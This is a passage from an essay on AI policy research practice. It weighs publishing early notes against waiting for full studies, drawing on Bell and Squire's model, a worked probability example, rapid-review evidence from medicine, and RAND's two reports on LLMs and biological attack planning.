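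Both writers have an interest in the conclusion. CAIP had failed to win money from most of the large donors in AI safety and expected to lose its staff, and the head of CeSIA tells readers to discount the argument because CeSIA does this kind of work. But both have direct experience of the meetings they describe. At least five congressional offices that CAIP met in December 2024 were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and telling them this required no new research.

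The more practical part of the argument is about draft bills. The CAIP director lists 11 "orphaned" policies that researchers have proposed but nobody has worked out in full. In 2020, for example, GovAI suggested that AI companies promise to share most of any enormous future profits with the rest of humanity. It proposed brackets for how much they would owe, but the director says nobody has written the clause a company would put in its charter.

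Writing the text of a bill can expose problems that a reviewer of a general paper would miss. When CAIP promoted its model bill, people kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. CAIP had considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but learned from its staff that the agency doesn't regulate and didn't want to enforce AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. American charities can do some of this work too. The law limits their lobbying, but lets them argue for a position in a study that presents the relevant facts fully and fairly.

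The usual objection is that successful advocacy for an unready idea can lock in a bad rule or make AI a partisan issue. The director's formula supports this objection, because a harmful proposal has a negative Q, and any increase in P then makes the result worse. A law is also harder to correct than a paper, because an author can post a revision in an afternoon while a legislature has to vote again.

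The head of CeSIA answers that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already flawed, and that the disagreement depends mostly on how likely people think a catastrophe is. If the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a clumsy law. Someone who puts that chance at 1% has much more reason to want the bill checked before anyone promotes it.

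## Publishing early and revising later

A paper is easier to correct than a law, so a think tank can publish a quick answer while a decision is still open and replace it with a more careful one later. The economists Clive Bell and Lyn Squire made the formal case for this in 2017. They call the early answer a provisional assessment, which researchers base on evidence they already have and deliver with an offer of fuller research.

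### Bell and Squire's model

In *Can drawing on preliminary findings boost the impact of evidence on policymaking?*, a blog post for the International Growth Centre, Bell and Squire summarize their argument about development economics, where officials in poor countries often decide on a project before anyone has finished studying it.

In their model, a policymaker must approve or reject a project. The date of the decision and the project's value to society are both uncertain, but the policymaker knows more about the date and a researcher knows more about the value. If the researcher can submit advice only once, working longer improves the advice but raises the risk that it comes too late.

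A provisional assessment eases this problem by giving the policymaker something to use if the decision comes early. It also gives the policymaker a reason to start talking to the researcher, who may then learn how much time is left. Bell and Squire prove that, in their model, having this option raises the probability of a correct decision. By "correct" they mean the better choice given what people could know at the time, even if the project later turns out badly.

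Bell and Squire give the example of a proposal in Ghana to offer remedial classes to children who had failed a national school exam. The researchers knew how many children needed the classes and what each place would cost, but not how many more children would pass. A randomized trial could have taken years. Instead they borrowed estimates from similar programs in other countries and used current wages to work out what a certificate was worth. The benefits exceeded the costs across a wide range of estimates, so they could safely recommend the classes. Bell and Squire accept that many early analyses won't be this clear. When they aren't, researchers should explain what further work they need and agree on a timetable with the policymaker.

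Bell and Squire also warn that an ambitious policymaker may use an early note to push through a pet project, even if the note's authors asked for more research. The same policymaker might have decided differently after reading a finished study. Bell and Squire respond that local researchers usually know which officials listen to advice and should use that knowledge. This is sensible but hard for a think tank that publishes on the open web, where anyone can use the note.

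### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the warning matters. Suppose a policymaker decides correctly 50% of the time without advice, 70% with a quick note and 90% with a full study. Let q be the chance that the decision comes before the study is ready, and assume that the note always arrives in time. The chance of a correct decision is then:

- Study only: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q, which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.4q.
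- Note only: 0.7, whatever q is.
- Both: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.7q, which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.2q.

If q is 0.2, publishing both the note and the study gives 0.86, against 0.82 for the study alone. But publishing the note can raise q. Work on the note may delay the study, or a minister may use the note as an excuse to decide sooner. If q rises to 0.4 as a result, the advantage disappears.

The calculation also assumes that the policymaker will follow the later study, but people who have publicly announced a policy are often reluctant to change it. Let a be the chance that the policymaker keeps the note's conclusion despite the study. In those cases the policymaker is right only 70% of the time, so publishing both gives a probability of being right of 0.9 − 0.2q − 0.2a(1 − q). This beats publishing the study alone only when a < q/(1 − q).

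| q | Study only | Both, if a = 0 | Both, if a = 0.5 | Both beats study only if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |

At q = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the early note lowers the probability of a correct decision from 0.82 to 0.78. A note adds little and can do harm when the decision will probably wait for the study, but if the decision is more likely than not to come before the study, the note helps no matter how stubborn the policymaker is.

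The limit on a also depends on how often the note is right. If it were right 80% of the time, the limit at q = 0.2 would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. If it were right only 60% of the time, the limit would fall to about 0.08, and almost any stubbornness would make publishing the note a mistake.

### How much accuracy do shortcuts cost?

The gap between 70% and 90% was a guess, but medical researchers have measured something similar by comparing two ways of summarizing the existing studies on a question. A systematic review tries to find and assess all of them by a fixed procedure. This takes an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication (Marshall, Marshall et al., 2019, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*). A rapid review shortens or skips some of the steps, for example by searching only one database.

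Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main results of 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, a network known for its strict methods, leaving out the studies that a given shortcut would have missed. Searching only PubMed, a large database of medical papers, altered the results least. It changed the estimated effect by at least 5% in 19% of the reviews and by at least 20% in about 10%, counting the few reviews that lost all their data. Using only the largest trial changed the estimate by 30% or more in about a third of the reviews. Searching only the last five years left around half of the reviews with no usable data. The shortcuts didn't consistently raise or lower the estimates.

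A different estimate doesn't always lead to different advice. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis of 60 Cochrane reviews, which found that shortcuts would probably have changed the conclusion in 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the method. Small comparisons of real reviews are mostly reassuring. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* (2016) includes one in which rapid and full appraisals of new medicines and technologies reached similar main conclusions in 20 of 21 cases.

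*A scoping review of rapid review methods* (2015) reports the comparison most like publishing early and revising later. Researchers checked six quick notes against the peer-reviewed versions that followed, and the conclusions differed in one case. The article also describes a rapid review that found potato peel effective for treating burns, while a systematic review covering the same dates found that it wasn't.

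People who use medical evidence will accept some of this risk. In *Trading certainty for speed* (2017), Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues gave 325 health officials, guideline writers and other users a hypothetical choice between a rapid review in three months and a perfectly reliable one in 18 months. The median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from the rapid review. Judging by the 60-review reanalysis, only the better shortcuts would meet that limit.

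AI policy is probably harder to summarize quickly than medicine. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) tested a fast review method on three Cochrane topics, with three people working separately on each. All six rapid reviews on cancer treatments kept the original conclusion, although on one of the two topics the Cochrane authors would have been less sure of it. The third topic was a public policy, giving poor families cash without conditions. Only one of the three rapid reviews on it kept the original conclusion, and the other two found too little evidence to conclude anything.

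The fast search for the cash-transfer topic had found 7 of the 21 relevant studies. The other 14 were all in journals outside PubMed or in "gray literature", which includes reports that organizations publish themselves. Much of the evidence on AI policy is gray literature, such as think tank reports, company documents and preprints. AI policy also has no equivalent of PubMed that covers most of the important work.

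A more basic difference is that when Heim wrote his one-day analysis, nobody had run an earlier version of the AI Diffusion Framework that he could take an estimate from. A rapid review needs existing studies to summarize, and the Ghanaian researchers could borrow results from other countries' remedial classes. The main danger in a paper like Heim's is a wrong assumption about how companies or governments will behave, and the medical studies don't measure that kind of error.

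Limiting a search to the last five years may do less harm in AI than in medicine, because it would miss many useful drug trials but very few tests of current AI models. A review that takes 67 weeks will also describe models that companies have already replaced, so the slow method loses some of its accuracy before the review is finished.

### RAND's two reports on biological attacks

RAND published an early report and then a follow-up on one of the most sensitive questions in AI policy, whether chatbots make it easier to plan a biological attack. The models tested in the two reports are long out of date, but the reports show what can happen to an early finding.

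The first came out in October 2023. RAND researchers had asked experts to play malicious actors in fictional scenarios and see how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, responded. RAND's summary, archived in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, describes the findings as preliminary. The models could produce worrying text, but the researchers left its practical effect to future research. RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) also called the work a "new preliminary study".

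At least one press report kept the caveat. The online magazine Impakter wrote that the chatbots had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack, though not explicit instructions. It also quoted the researchers' warning that their results "do not yet provide a full understanding" of the real-world effect, and said the final report would address whether the chatbots added anything to what was already online. One article can't show how most readers understood the report, but the researchers had given journalists a clear statement of what was missing.

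The second report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), answered much of that question three months later. Mouton, Lucas and Guest organized 15 teams, 12 of which formed the main experiment. Each team had three members, who could each work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four of the 12 teams could use only the internet, and eight could also use one of two language models. Specialists in biology and security then scored the teams' written plans from 1 to 9 for how workable they were.

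The teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). None of the 15 plans was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan such an attack.

With only 12 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so access to a language model could have improved a plan by most of a point. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model, and recommended a larger study.

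The more careful report also drew a complaint of overstatement. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by a nonstate actor. Walsh objects that the teams had only written plans and that RAND didn't name the models, which makes it hard to know where else the result applies. RAND had introduced the study in its own newsletter by asking whether AI can "be used to launch a large-scale biological attack" (*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024), a much broader question than the one the teams tested.

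The timing favors early publication. On October 30, 2023, about two weeks after the first report, President Biden ordered companies with the most advanced models to test whether people could use them to make biological weapons. The second report appeared 12 weeks later, so an official working on the order in October could have read only the preliminary version. But most of the order was presumably written by the time the first report came out, and there is no sign that RAND's report influenced it.

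But an official who read only the first report may well have ended up more worried than the second one justified. The reports don't contradict each other, since a model can produce worrying text that is no more useful than a web search. A busy reader could still miss that distinction, and *a* in the worked example represents this situation. To estimate *a*, someone would have to ask officials what they believed before and after the second report.

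The second report was also followed by a paper with a different answer, though for newer models. On December 31, 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security. It is an Expert Insights piece, not a research report.

Stronger experimental evidence followed in February 2026 with *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core laboratory tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help modestly on other measures. People who had them tended to get further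 through the tasks, and in a later analysis of the pooled results, their success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues tested practical work, which Mouton and colleagues had left out, and preregistered their main measure. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result can't rule out a sizable effect in either direction. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out six months later. By then, AI companies had released newer models. Final reports in this field are often provisional too, so researchers should date the conclusions in them as carefully as they would in an early note.

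### Substack posts and Key Updates

RAND's AGI researchers use their Substack newsletter to publish early. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the newsletter's founders, Mitre and Predd, call it an "experiment" in sharing ideas and hypotheses in time for an urgent public debate. They describe it as "a complement to (not a substitute for)" RAND's longer research and say that RAND's principles of objectivity and rigor still apply.

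This is looser than Bell and Squire's proposal. Mitre and Predd don't commit RAND to following each post with a study, and a hypothesis with no planned follow-up is ordinary commentary. The newsletter would come closer to Bell and Squire's model if each post linked to the project testing its claim and RAND updated the post when the project ended.

RAND has another way of saving time without reducing its checks. It released one report on AI and biological research tools with a notice that the text had completed quality assurance but "was not professionally copyedited". Skipping the copyedit does little harm when the readers are technical, but it could do more harm than good if the intended reader is a senior official with only ten minutes to spare.

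The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, combines a long annual review with shorter updates. The full report takes a long time to produce. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

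A lot changed in those 13 months. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. (The half-hour figure is now well out of date.) The team therefore published two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025, the first on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second on safeguards and risk management.

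The Key Updates have an advantage over most early notes because readers know roughly when the next full edition is coming. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so a minister has less to announce prematurely. A think tank can copy the schedule, but if it recommends a policy, a minister could still announce it too early.

Bell and Squire blame academic journals for the shortage of provisional assessments, since journals seldom publish them and economists build careers on journal articles. They propose that donors pay researchers a fee for each assessment plus a bonus on delivery, with quick independent reviews to check quality. A think tank can already publish what it likes, but it is tempted to skip the follow-up because the early note gets most of the attention and the staff have moved on to the next subject. A funder could discourage this by withholding part of the grant until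 the fuller study is published.

### What to put in an early note

Bell and Squire ask for a well-defined policy question, standard methods and, where the answer is uncertain, a clear account of the research still needed. For a note on AI policy, the authors should give readers four pieces of information on the first page:

- **How confident they are.** A probability or a range is better than "may" or "could". Authors should give it separately for each main claim, because they can be almost certain what a new rule requires and quite unsure how China will respond to it.
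- **What they haven't checked.** Perhaps no outsider has read the draft, or nobody has rerun the calculations. If a language model sorted the documents, readers need to know whether anyone did the kind of validation that Toner describes.
- **What would change the conclusion.** RAND's first report could have specified how much better the teams with chatbots would have to score before its authors called the risk serious. An official who has seen such a test in advance can change course later without appearing to have blundered, which should make the early conclusion less likely to stick.
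- **When the fuller work is due.** The official can then judge whether the decision can wait. If the authors have no money or staff for a follow-up, they should admit it, so that nobody delays a decision for a study that isn't coming.

When the fuller study is ready, the authors should link to it at the top of the original note and explain there what has changed, because people will keep using the link they saved.
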